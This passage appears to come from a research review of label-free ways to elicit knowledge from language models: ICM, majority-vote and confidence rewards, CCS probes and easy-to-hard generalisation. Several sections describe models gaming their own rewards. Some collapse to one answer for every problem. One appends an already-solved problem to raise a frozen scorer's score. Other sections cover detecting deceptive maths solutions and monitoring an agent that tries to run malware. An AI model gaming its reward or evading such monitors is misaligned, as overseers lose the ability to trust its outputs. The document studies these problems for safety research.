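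Wen and colleagues call mutual predictability the most important part of their method, ICM, while Shrivastava and colleagues find bootstrapping and consistency the most useful. These views overlap, because bootstrapping also chooses labels that the model can predict from other labels, but it does so without ICM's slow search. ICM recomputes the predictability of the whole set for each proposed label, so the compute it needs grows with the square of the number of labels. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, ICM took hours to label 256 examples on four H200 chips, while bootstrapping with up to 128 examples in the prompt labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

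Some of ICM's published results also need correction. On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule in Wen and colleagues' experiments used the true labels, requiring all answers with the same true label to receive the same prediction. For example, the data set contains four incompatible false answers to a question about the biggest European city that isn't a capital. Under the rule these four must share a label, and they can't all be true, so the only consistent choice is to label them all false. The score of 90.9% may therefore be partly due to leaked answers.

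The prompts also ended in a stray space, after which Llama tends to predict a number instead of a word. Removing the space improved the model's results without examples, so the original comparison probably overstated ICM's gain. On the gender task, Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% without examples, compared with about 65% in Wen and colleagues' report. They aren't sure that the space explains the difference, but a model that starts at 75% has little left to elicit before it reaches 80%.

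Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with its published code, although ICM's authors confirmed that the settings were right. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to 46% before the search finished. Someone with true labels could have stopped it in time, but ICM is meant for cases without any. Other researchers told the team of similar problems. However, one of ICM's authors had replicated the findings with separate code and another model, and Alizadeh and colleagues got the method to work on moral judgements. The search seems to work often but not reliably.

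The ceiling set by true labels is also low in these comparisons. Wen and colleagues trained on about 2,000 to 2,500 examples per data set. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000, fine-tuning on true labels gained roughly another 10 points. The simple unsupervised methods gained less, in most cases nothing, and some runs fell to between 50% and 55%. They didn't test ICM at this size. A few thousand true labels may do little more than show the model the task, which unlabelled examples can also do, while larger sets probably teach it something new.

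### What the theory proves

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer an explanation of why models can improve without outside feedback. They define the coherence of a set of answers by letting the model predict them one after another:

coherence = Σ log₂ P(answer n | answers 1 to n − 1)

If the order of the answers makes no difference, this is the logarithm of the probability the model gives the whole set. Its negative is the number of bits needed to write the answers down using the model's predictions, so a coherent set compresses well.

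In their example, there is a 30% chance that a person takes mayonnaise with both burgers and fries. The other 70% is split equally among four combinations, with mustard or some other sauce on the burger and ketchup or some other sauce on the fries. Mayonnaise twice is the most coherent pair of answers, at log₂ 0.3 = −1.7, compared with −2.5 for mustard and ketchup. But mustard on the burger and ketchup on the fries each have a probability of 35%, while mayonnaise has only 30% on either. Maximising coherence therefore maximises the chance of getting every answer right at once, but can mean getting fewer right on average.

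ICM's score differs from coherence because ICM predicts each answer from all the others, not just the earlier ones. In the example, mayonnaise on one food makes mayonnaise on the other certain, so the pair gets a perfect mutual predictability of 0. It would still get 0 if its probability were 0.1% instead of 30%, although its coherence would fall to −10. By itself, mutual predictability can't distinguish a likely set of answers from an unlikely set whose members imply one another.

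Qiu and colleagues prove two main results about coherence, and both involve some true labels. One limits how far a labelling's accuracy on N randomly chosen questions with known answers can differ from its accuracy on the full set. With probability 1 − δ, the difference is at most

√[(−2 × coherence + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

So more coherent labellings have a smaller gap. But if the model predicts each of 2,560 yes-or-no labels with a probability of 0.8, the coherence is about −824. Even with 2,560 known answers and δ at 0.05, the limit on the gap is then 57 percentage points, which guarantees almost nothing. With a probability of 0.99 for each label, the limit would be about 13 points.

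The other result concerns a learner that balances accuracy on known labels against the number of bits needed to encode its answers. Penalising bits is a form of regularisation, which discourages the learner from fitting chance patterns in the data. Qiu and colleagues prove that a particular lower bound on the learner's accuracy is highest when the model used to count the bits is as close as possible to the process that generates the true answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest one available. They stress that the method with the best lower bound may not be the most accurate, and they haven't compared coherence with other kinds of regularisation.

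ICM and bootstrapping use no known labels beyond what the model absorbed in pretraining. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that maximising coherence alone gives the same result as the learner in the theorem if the number of unlabelled questions is chosen well, but their argument rests on two approximations that they don't prove. So the theory doesn't yet explain learning without additional labels, which is the case that matters most for supervision. It also predicts failure when the true answers are less coherent, according to the model, than typical false ones.

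In one experiment, the researchers asked GPT-5 for honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and for convincing but wrong ones. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it scored each one separately. But when the researchers measured how much solutions to related problems helped to predict one another, the honest ones scored higher. A weak supervisor might therefore detect deception in solutions it can't follow. However, GPT-5 produced these deceptive solutions on request, and deception by a model trained to deceive might be harder to detect.

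In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly rewrote its answers to 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions to make them more coherent with one another. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The answers had become more coherent in tone, which the objective rewards just as it rewards agreement about facts. Qiu and colleagues say they picked a setting that shows this effect especially clearly.

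### What people still supply

ICM needs no labels, but someone must still specify what the labels mean. The claim "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B" is a short instruction that relies on the model's understanding of "helpful" and "harmless". When Wen and colleagues used an undisclosed preference for poems that mention the sun and asked only which poem was better, ICM did no better than guessing. They accept that people would still have to write the principles an assistant should follow and check that the model interprets them as intended.

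People also supply the consistency rule, and on some tasks the method depends on it. Without the rule, the search on Alpaca almost always ended with the same label for every claim. A rule such as "A can't be better than B if B is better than A" is safe because it follows from the meaning of "better". A more detailed rule can easily give away answers, as the TruthfulQA rule shows.

People also choose the data, and that choice can provide much of the guidance a supervisor would give. Alpaca's pairs appear in both orders, so exactly half of the claims are true. The GSM8K test set has one right and one wrong solution per problem. Shrivastava and colleagues describe such conditions as ideal, with roughly balanced labels, an objective answer to every question, and no other feature of the data that stands out more than the truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) followed up with less favourable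 data in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* and found no technique that worked reliably.

ICM shows which labels are hard for the model to predict from the rest, and these are the ones worth asking people for when a supervisor can collect only a few. For groups the model had little information about, Mahbub and colleagues got substantially better results by asking people the questions where the model was least certain than by asking the same number of arbitrary questions.

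## Rewards the model computes from its own answers

ICM first searches for a coherent set of labels and then trains on it. Reinforcement learning can instead use a proxy reward computed from the model's own outputs during training, which requires no labels and no separate search. But the reward changes with every update, and the model can raise it without getting more answers right.

### Agreement, self-certainty and low entropy

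Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, rewarded agreement. They sampled many solutions to a problem and gave each one

reward = 1 if its final answer is the most common one, otherwise 0

This is ordinary RLVR with a vote in place of the answer key. (The winner needs only more votes than any other answer, so "majority voting" is a loose name.)

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, rewarded confidence in each next token:

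self-certainty = average over the solution's tokens of KL(U ‖ p)

Here p is the model's distribution over the next token, and U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, rewarded low entropy:

reward = −(average over the solution's tokens of H(p)), where H(p) = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

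Both measure confidence, but they can disagree, as a vocabulary of only four tokens shows.

| Next-token probabilities | Self-certainty | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.27 | 0.79 |

Self-certainty is highest in the last row, where two tokens have almost no probability, but entropy is lowest in the middle row, where one token has nearly all of it.

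The early results were impressive. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the AIME 2024 problems without the answers, and its score on those problems rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. With self-certainty as the reward, Qwen2.5-3B improved from 54.4% to 61.2% on MATH-500, compared with 63.6% when trained with an answer key. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, self-certainty training raised its score from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training with the answer key did not improve it. Agarwal and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only to lower its entropy matched or outperformed models trained by reinforcement learning on 60,000 labelled examples.

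Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping*, compared all three rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which already followed instructions.

| Reward | MATH-500 | Average of six maths benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 74.2% | 33.2% |
| Majority vote | 75.0% | 38.1% |
| Low entropy | 74.6% | 35.7% |
| Self-certainty | 74.4% | 34.8% |
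| Answer key | 75.2% | 38.3% |

No reward, including one based on the answer key, raised the MATH-500 score by more than one point. Much of the larger gains elsewhere probably comes from learning to answer in the expected form. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), which also uses entropy as the reward, reports that its Qwen maths models often scored near zero at first because they struggled to follow instructions. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial gains from a single unlabelled prompt and about ten updates. Such limited training can hardly teach much mathematics, so it must mostly elicit what the model already knows.

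### How sharpening works

Suppose a model gives its most common answer with probability p, and training fully optimises the majority-vote reward with a KL penalty of strength β. The new probability is

p_new = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The probabilities of the remaining answers shrink in proportion. Three rounds give the following results when β is 1 and each round's penalty is measured from the previous round's model.

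| | Most common answer | Second answer | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Round 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Round 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Round 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

In the café problem, if the model's most common answer is the correct one, £52, accuracy rises from 40% to 93%. If its most common answer is £42, which is wrong, accuracy falls from 35% to 4%. This shift towards answers the model already favours is called sharpening. If the penalty were always measured against the original model, the process would stop at 0.64.

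*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that repeated rounds drive the probability of the initial majority answer towards 1, provided that the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar result. In the limit, the solutions that lead to the majority answer keep their original proportions, so the model finds no new way to solve the problem. He, Zuo and colleagues extend the analysis to the other rewards that depend only on the model's own outputs, which they call intrinsic.

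In another experiment, Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for low entropy. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in the answer it already gave, right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

### When the vote is wrong

A vote can be wrong because of sampling. If a model gives the correct answer, £52, 40% of the time and £42 35% of the time, £42 will often win among eight samples, and more samples would help. But if £42 is the model's most common answer, more samples only make the wrong result more certain. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two kinds of error and notes that detecting the second kind generally requires outside supervision. Huang and colleagues give a real case, a question about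 the remainder when −11,213,141 is divided by 18. The correct answer is 13, but the most common answer was 4, so the solutions that reached 13 got no reward.

Training can still help when most majority answers are wrong. At the start of Zuo and colleagues' AIME run, only 37% of the majority answers were right, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them didn't match the wrong majority answer, so they correctly earned 0. Zuo and colleagues call these correct rewards "lucky hits".

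The 92% reward accuracy is less reassuring than it sounds, because the model solved only about 13% of the problems per attempt. Giving every solution a reward of 0 would have been about 87% accurate and taught the model nothing. When the vote is wrong, all the positive rewards go to a wrong answer, and GRPO's advantage formula reinforces the winning answer more strongly when it has fewer votes. The most common answer initially had 16.6% of the votes on average, and with that share, each solution that gives it gets an advantage of about 2.2.

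The benefit may instead come from effects on other problems. He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which more than 40% of the model's 64 samples agreed on the same wrong answer. After 100 updates on these problems, none of the votes matched the true answers, but the model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved. The researchers suggest that training made the model more decisive in general, which helps on any problem where its leading answer is right.

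In a smaller test, they trained the model separately on each of six problems where its most confident solution was usually wrong. Two other problems changed from wrong to right, but these were the same two that had changed when the model trained on them directly, so they were unusually favourable cases. Random rewards can also improve Qwen models, so showing that the votes contributed would require a random-reward control.

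### From improvement to collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes for much longer and measured its average accuracy on three competitions that were not in the training data. When the training problems came from MATH or older AIME competitions, the best score was about as high as with an answer key. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 updates, at about 75% of the level reached with an answer key, and then collapsed. Accuracy also collapsed when the model trained on MATH for more than two passes.

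The reward jumped just as the accuracy fell. After the collapse, the model wrote almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. This maximises the majority-voting reward, because every vote is then unanimous and every solution earns 1.

It also explains why Rahman and colleagues' Qwen2.5-3B answered 0 to science questions. After 846 updates, the model correctly calculated that a solution required 68.4 g of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer and earned the full reward. Once all the answers agree, GRPO's advantages are zero, so the reward no longer changes the model.

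He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with five intrinsic rewards. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples per problem, but nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. With majority voting, a KL penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 updates. Runs with more samples per problem collapsed sooner, within 180 updates with 32 samples and 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer lasted a full pass through the data. Even the most stable combination of settings failed after about 1,000 updates.

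The rewards failed in different ways:

- With majority voting and self-certainty, accuracy declined gradually.
- Rewarding the probability of the whole solution made the solutions too short. If every token has a probability of 0.99, a solution of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.37 and one of 1,000 tokens has 0.00004.
- Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict and lowers the average.

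Whether computing the reward with a fixed copy of the model is safer depends on what the copy does. When Zhao and colleagues used a frozen model to score self-certainty, the student learned within about 100 updates to append an extra problem that it had already solved. This raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. Using the current model to compute the score prevented this in their experiments. Shafayat and colleagues made training more stable by taking all the majority votes from the original model and keeping them fixed. The student can't influence these fixed labels, but a frozen scorer scores whatever text the student writes, including padding.

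Shafayat and colleagues also showed that a developer could stop training at the right time by checking accuracy on 1% of DAPO, or about 174 problems, using the correct answers. Training only on the third of the problems where the original model's votes agreed most required no correct answers and greatly delayed the collapse. The resulting model did about as well as one trained on all of DAPO with the answer key.

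### Why many problems are riskier than a few

He and colleagues trained a model on sets of 32 to 16,384 DAPO problems, with 600 updates of 32 problems in every run. Runs with up to 128 problems stayed stable, and runs with 512 or more collapsed. The model saw each problem 600 times in the 32-problem run and soon settled on an answer to it, whereas it saw most problems only once in the 16,384-problem run.

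This makes test-time training, in which the model trains on the unlabelled problems it has to answer, a relatively safe use of these rewards. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 raised the model's scores on both AMC and AIME without a collapse. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on a small set, the votes soon become unanimous and training stops changing the model before it learns the shortcut of giving every problem the same answer.

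The theory of sharpening considers one problem at a time, so it can explain why a model becomes sure of a wrong answer but not why it gives the same answer to unrelated problems. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on what the problems share. In his simplest model, each of N problems has two possible answers, + and −, and the log-odds of answering + to problem i are

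z_i = u_i + λv

The number u_i affects only problem i, while v affects all of them, like a general habit of answering 0. The strength of this shared influence is λ. Training on majority votes changes z_i at a rate proportional to

F(z_i) / N + λ² × (average of F over all problems)

F is the average push that a vote gives the model on one problem, and it is always towards the answer the model already prefers. With three samples per vote, F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the model's probability of answering +.

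If half the problems lean towards + and half towards −, their pushes on v cancel out. But chance makes the split slightly uneven, and the imbalance grows while most problems are undecided (p between about 0.21 and 0.79). Each problem becomes decided through the F/N term, which weakens as problems are added, while the shared term does not. A larger data set therefore gives the common habit more time to take over.

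The critical number of problems is approximately

N_c = 2.6 / (λ² × G)

where G is larger when the model starts out less certain. If λ is 0.1 and the model initially gives its preferred answer 62% of the time, G is about 0.51 and the formula gives roughly 510 problems. In Ding's simulations with these settings, the threshold was 536. Above it, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% as every problem converged on the same answer. Doubling λ cuts the threshold to about a quarter. Models that start out confident enough never collapse in this theory, which fits Shafayat and colleagues' success with the problems on which the votes agreed most.

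Ding tested the idea on a small Transformer that saw six digits and judged whether the first three had the larger sum. When trained on its own votes, the ordinary network often came to give the same answer to every input, and this happened more often as the number of problems grew. In another version, he swapped the two halves of each input and subtracted the network's output for the swapped input from its output for the original. This cancels any change that pushes all answers the same way, and this version never collapsed. When he added back a shared bias, the collapse returned, and with a strong enough bias almost every run failed. This is good evidence that the shared direction causes the collapse in this network.

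This is harder to turn into a remedy. The subtraction works because swapping the halves always reverses the right answer, and most questions lack this symmetry. Ding also tried a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced across problems. The bonus stopped the network from always giving the same answer, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network settled on an arbitrary rule that used both answers. Predictions based on the untrained network matched the outcome in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse, though they ranked the runs by risk fairly well. Ding did not test pretrained language models, which may share many directions of this kind.

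### What the timing of collapse predicts

He et al. propose using the collapse to test how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning with correct answers. They record the training update at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards match the true rewards. Among seven OLMo, Llama and Qwen models, those that collapsed later gained more from training with correct answers. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than the full training runs.

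The paper describes the test as label-free, but checking whether a reward matches the true reward requires the answer key. Of the seven collapses, three occurred between updates 14 and 22 and four between updates 112 and 195, so the correlation may mostly reflect a difference between two groups of models.

In a separate comparison, larger models collapsed sooner than smaller ones of the same type. Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed well before Qwen3-1.7B-Base. This is discouraging for using these rewards on more capable models, but the comparison covers only a few small models, and Zuo and colleagues found that larger models gained more from test-time training.

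### New ability or sharper output

A model that gives its usual best answer more often will score higher without being able to solve any new problems. One way to distinguish this from learning to solve new problems is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The table shows the effect of three rounds of sharpening on two problems that start with the probabilities in the sharpening example. The right answer is the most common one in the first problem, with probability 0.40, and the second most common in the other, with 0.35.

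| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer on problem 1 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| Right answer on problem 2 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Average pass@1 | 37.5% | 49% |
| Average pass@16 | 99.9% | 74% |

When Zhu and Kang trained a model entirely on wrong labels, it scored better with one attempt and worse with sixteen than before training. If training had added new ability, pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct) would rise even at large k, because the model would solve problems it had almost never solved before. Multiple-choice problems are unsuitable for this test because random guessing among four options already gives a pass@16 of 99%.

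He and colleagues argue that majority voting does add ability. They compared a single attempt by the trained model with the most common of 1,024 answers from the original model. The trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 68.1% and the original's vote 50.8%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the scores were 48.9% and 37.3%. (They give the benchmark as AIME 2024, but the trained models' scores match those that Zuo and colleagues report for AMC.)

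This shows that the training did more than sharpen each problem's initial majority answer. If the majority answers had never changed, as the theorem assumes, a single attempt by the trained model could not have beaten the original model's vote. But the original model could do more than its vote of 1,024 answers indicates. The vote got problem 2 wrong, although the model solved that problem in a third of its attempts. Comparing pass@1,024 before and after training would better test whether the training extended what the model could do.

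The original models also seem to have been underperforming. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of MATH-500's five difficulty levels. Before training, it scored 25.9% on the easiest problems and 36.3% on those of middle difficulty, a pattern that is hard to explain by how difficult the mathematics is. Training raised the score on the easiest problems to 71.2% and cut the average response to them from 2,339 tokens to 624. The gain was 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest. Training seems largely to have stopped the model from rambling, which is useful for eliciting ability it already had but doesn't add new mathematical ability.

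Zhao and colleagues note that researchers have asked the same question about RLVR with correct answers, so the dispute isn't only about proxy rewards. Sharpening is acceptable if the aim is elicitation, but it elicits whatever answer the model prefers, and a weak supervisor may be unable to tell when that answer is wrong.

### Checks that don't depend on agreement

Some rewards, which He et al. call external rewards, need neither labels nor the model's own assessment of its answers. They can come from unlabelled text, where the model predicts the next passage and the actual passage serves as the answer, or from tasks where a solution is easier to check than to find. For example, a program can run code against tests, verify a proof, or check an integral by evaluating it at a few points.

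With such a check, solutions are no longer rewarded for agreeing with each other. If every solution to the café problem gives £42, and a program lists the meals and adds up their prices, all the rewards are 0 and the wrong answer does not become more likely. If the right answer starts with a probability of 0.35 and is rewarded, the sharpening formula raises it to 0.92 after three rounds, whereas majority voting lowered it to 0.04. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines majority voting with tool checks, so that a popular wrong answer does not automatically become the label.

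He and colleagues' own experiment is a less clear example. Their models wrote arithmetic expressions to reach a target number, then judged whether their own expressions were correct, although a program could have checked this exactly. Using these judgements as the reward worked much better than rewarding low entropy and did not collapse. But Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with only one of two verification prompts. The version trained to follow instructions worked with both and rose from above 60% to over 80%.

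A program checks only what someone has written it to check. If the only test is the original menu of two soups and two mains, training will also reward code that adds the two numbers instead of multiplying them, because both give four.

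## When the most prominent concept is not the one wanted

If no program can check the answers, a method that uses no labels has to rely on what the model itself represents. The main objection to such methods is that they find whichever concept is most prominent in the model, and this may not be truth. The objection has five premises:

1. A method without labels picks out a concept by some property, such as consistency or predictability. This is simply how the methods work.
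2. Many concepts besides truth have that property. For contrast-consistent search (CCS), there is a proof.
3. Among the concepts that qualify, the method settles on the most salient one. Experiments with inserted words and opinions support this.
4. On tasks that people can't check, something other than truth may be more salient. Tests from 2026 on more realistic data give some evidence for this.
5. People who can't check the answers can't tell which concept the method has found. This needs no experiment, but a challenge about Ancient Greek provides a real example.

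Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call a feature salient when a data set varies a lot along that feature's direction in the model's activations. Suppose true and false statements form two equal groups whose centres are 4 units apart, and the statements a certain character accepts and rejects form two equal groups whose centres are 6 units apart. Truth then contributes a variance of 2² = 4, and the character's opinion contributes 3² = 9. If the two directions are perpendicular, a method that picks the direction of greatest variance will find the opinion.

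### A perfect score for any concept

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions can achieve a perfect CCS loss. Let h be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, and set p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. Then

loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The property could be whether the question mentions a price. The probe would then answer "yes" to "Does it cost £52 to order every meal?" and "no" to every question about the number of meals, with zero loss on both kinds of question.

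A second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any other set of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers and has the same loss. To construct it, one replaces both probabilities p with 1 − p wherever the answers should change, so 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. (The proof uses a corrected version of the loss, because the original slightly favours low probabilities.)

These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can represent them or that training would find them. Still, they mean that if CCS finds truth, the loss alone can't be the reason.

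### Inserted words and opinions

To see which concept training finds in practice, the same paper used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. They tried CCS and two standard methods that ignore consistency: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variance, and k-means clustering.

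PCA, k-means and CCS all classified the reviews well without the extra words, but with them accuracy fell to chance. PCA and k-means mostly sorted the reviews by the inserted word, and so did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights. The original CCS method keeps only the probe with the lowest loss, so results from all 50 may make it look less stable than it would be in use.

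Nobody would add such words to real data, so the researchers next inserted an opinion. Each prompt stated that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. However, the prompt also introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everybody copies, so agreeing with her was a natural way to continue the text. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may instead have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. With a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's view several times.

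In a subtler version, the prompt didn't include Alice's opinion on the text being classified. Alice sorted texts by topic, and the examples in the prompt showed her giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes matched Alice's wrong answers for companies while classifying other topics well. PCA and k-means were mostly unaffected.

The choice of prompt also matters when nobody has added a distraction. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the methods did better with Chinchilla when it was prompted to interpret each question literally. A supervisor without labels could not tell which prompt was better.

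One reply is that only a few concepts in a model behave like truth, so people could list them all and pick the right one. In a post about the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues answer that a capable model has to represent what many different people and groups believe to predict what they write, and each set of beliefs can be consistent. They put the chance that CCS won't directly help with alignment at over 95%, and the chance that consistency methods in general won't at about 70%.

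Their evidence for this last point is weaker than their confidence in it. They built a data set of propositions that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, and tried to show that CCS would find those beliefs, but the probes were inconsistent and had low accuracy. Most of them still thought the hypothesis was 90–95% likely to be right, and they list a weak model and a bug in their code among the possible explanations for the result.

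### A preference that nobody mentioned

Wen and colleagues argue that ICM overcomes this problem because it also requires each label to be predictable from the others. But that requirement doesn't favour true labels either. If every label agrees with Alice, a model that has learned the pattern can predict each one from the others almost perfectly.

They designed their test with a hidden preference for poems about the sun so that ICM would fail. A person asked only which poem was better would also have failed, so the result is little evidence of a weakness particular to ICM. It does help clarify what salience requires. Llama surely represents whether a poem mentions the sun, but nothing in the task connected that feature with "better", so the search had no basis for choosing it over ordinary ideas of quality. A concept has to be prominent given the way people describe the task, and people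 can only describe what they know they want.

### Learning from easy questions

Another way to specify the concept, called easy-to-hard generalisation, is to label questions that people can answer and hope that the model applies the same standard to harder ones. Unlike ordinary weak supervision, this approach uses correct labels, but only for easy questions. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* helped establish it in 2024.

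Experiments with probes were also encouraging. Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on one set of simple statements, such as comparisons of two numbers, often worked on statements about other subjects. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended this finding to statements joined by "and" or "or", and to question answering.

The transfer seems to weaken when the harder questions require more steps. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) report that probes generalise much less well when checking a statement takes even a few steps. Their tasks ranged from "The city of Paris is in France" to counting the cities in a list that meet two conditions, and also included sums with up to three operations. Work that people can't check will often be difficult because of the number of steps it takes.

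### Tests with competing concepts

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested both approaches under less favourable conditions. They used base versions of Llama 3.1 and had the model judge each claim immediately, without written reasoning. They compared several methods:

- **Prompting** without examples, with randomly labelled examples, or with bootstrapping.
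- **Unsupervised probes**, trained with CCS or PCA.
- **An easy-to-hard probe**, trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.
- **Mixtures and ensembles** of these probes.

Prompts and probes that used true labels served as upper bounds on performance. The unsupervised probes also benefited from true labels, which Canavan and colleagues used to decide which end of each probe meant "true".

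In the first challenge, Canavan and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter model on data with a competing concept. In GSM8K, the grade-school maths problems, the model had to pick the correct solution from a pair, and they added an irrelevant feature to one of the two at random. The other two data sets already contained a competing concept, and only the wording of the prompt indicated which concept to use.

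| Task | Competing concept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the correct maths solution | A professor's stated answer | Most methods lost over 10 points |
| Choose the correct maths solution | Extra punctuation | Most stayed within 5 points |
| Choose the correct maths solution | Past or future tense | Most stayed within 2 points |
| Judge whether a political statement is factually correct | Left- or right-wing stance | All but the PCA ensembles followed the stance more than the facts |
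| Judge whether a comment is sexually explicit | Toxicity | All but bootstrapping followed toxicity about as much or more |

When the prompt asked about political stance instead of facts, every method's answers matched stance better, as they should, even those of the easy-to-hard probe, whose training labels were only about truth. So the model could represent the requested concept, but the prompt wasn't enough to switch most methods from one concept to the other.

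These results support the objection better than the experiment with "Banana" and "Shed" does, because political stance and toxicity occur in real data, but the case is still incomplete. Canavan and colleagues' only evidence that stance is more salient than factual correctness is that the methods find it. They have no separate measure of salience that could have predicted the result. A small model may also be unable to tell whether many political statements are correct, in which case it has little knowledge of correctness for the methods to find.

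The experiments didn't include ICM itself, but bootstrapping produces labels about as accurate as ICM's on standard data. They also didn't include fine-tuning or models that reason before answering. A model that worked through the maths might be less influenced by the professor.

### Data with few wrong answers

The second challenge was imbalanced data. Someone looking for misconduct by AI agents will mostly have examples of good behaviour. This should be a problem for CCS, which subtracts the average of the "Yes" versions and the average of the "No" versions. If every claim in the data is correct, all the "Yes" versions are true and all the "No" versions are false, so subtracting the averages removes the information about truth along with the information about the word.

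On GSM8K, this happened when all the training solutions were correct, and CCS and PCA did much worse than on balanced data. But when all the solutions were wrong, they did as well as on balanced data or better. The same argument predicts that they should fail in that case too, so the explanation must be incomplete.

A more realistic test used Ctrl-Z, a set of ten-step command sequences from an AI agent that was either doing its assigned job or trying to download and run malware. Canavan and colleagues scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen safe sequence above a randomly chosen malicious one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

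When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded 0.75, reaching 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model. This probe never trains on the command sequences, so their balance can't affect it. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe scored only 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 on balanced data.

The unsupervised methods did poorly even with balanced data. In their post on the work, Canavan and colleagues attribute this to salient features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences were about equally long, so a probe that sorts them by length does not separate malicious sequences from safe ones.

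A probe trained only to compare numbers detected malware remarkably well, scoring 0.87, but part of that score may reflect differences in authorship rather than malicious intent. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones.

### Questions without a definite answer

The third challenge was to recognise when a question has no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political value judgements, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, wrong solutions low scores, and the political claims scores in between. They measured

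relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (mean of G − mean of P)²]

where G stands for the scores on GSM8K and P for the scores on political claims. Suppose half of the maths solutions score +2 and half score −2, so Var(G) is 4.

| Scores on political claims | Relative confidence |
|---|---|
| All 0 | 100% |
| Half +2, half −2 | 50% |
| All +4 | 33% |

The 70-billion-parameter model had no trouble with the maths, and some methods ranked the solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. But none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached a relative confidence of 60%. CCS largely separated mathematics from politics, as in the last row of the table. Bootstrapping ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct.

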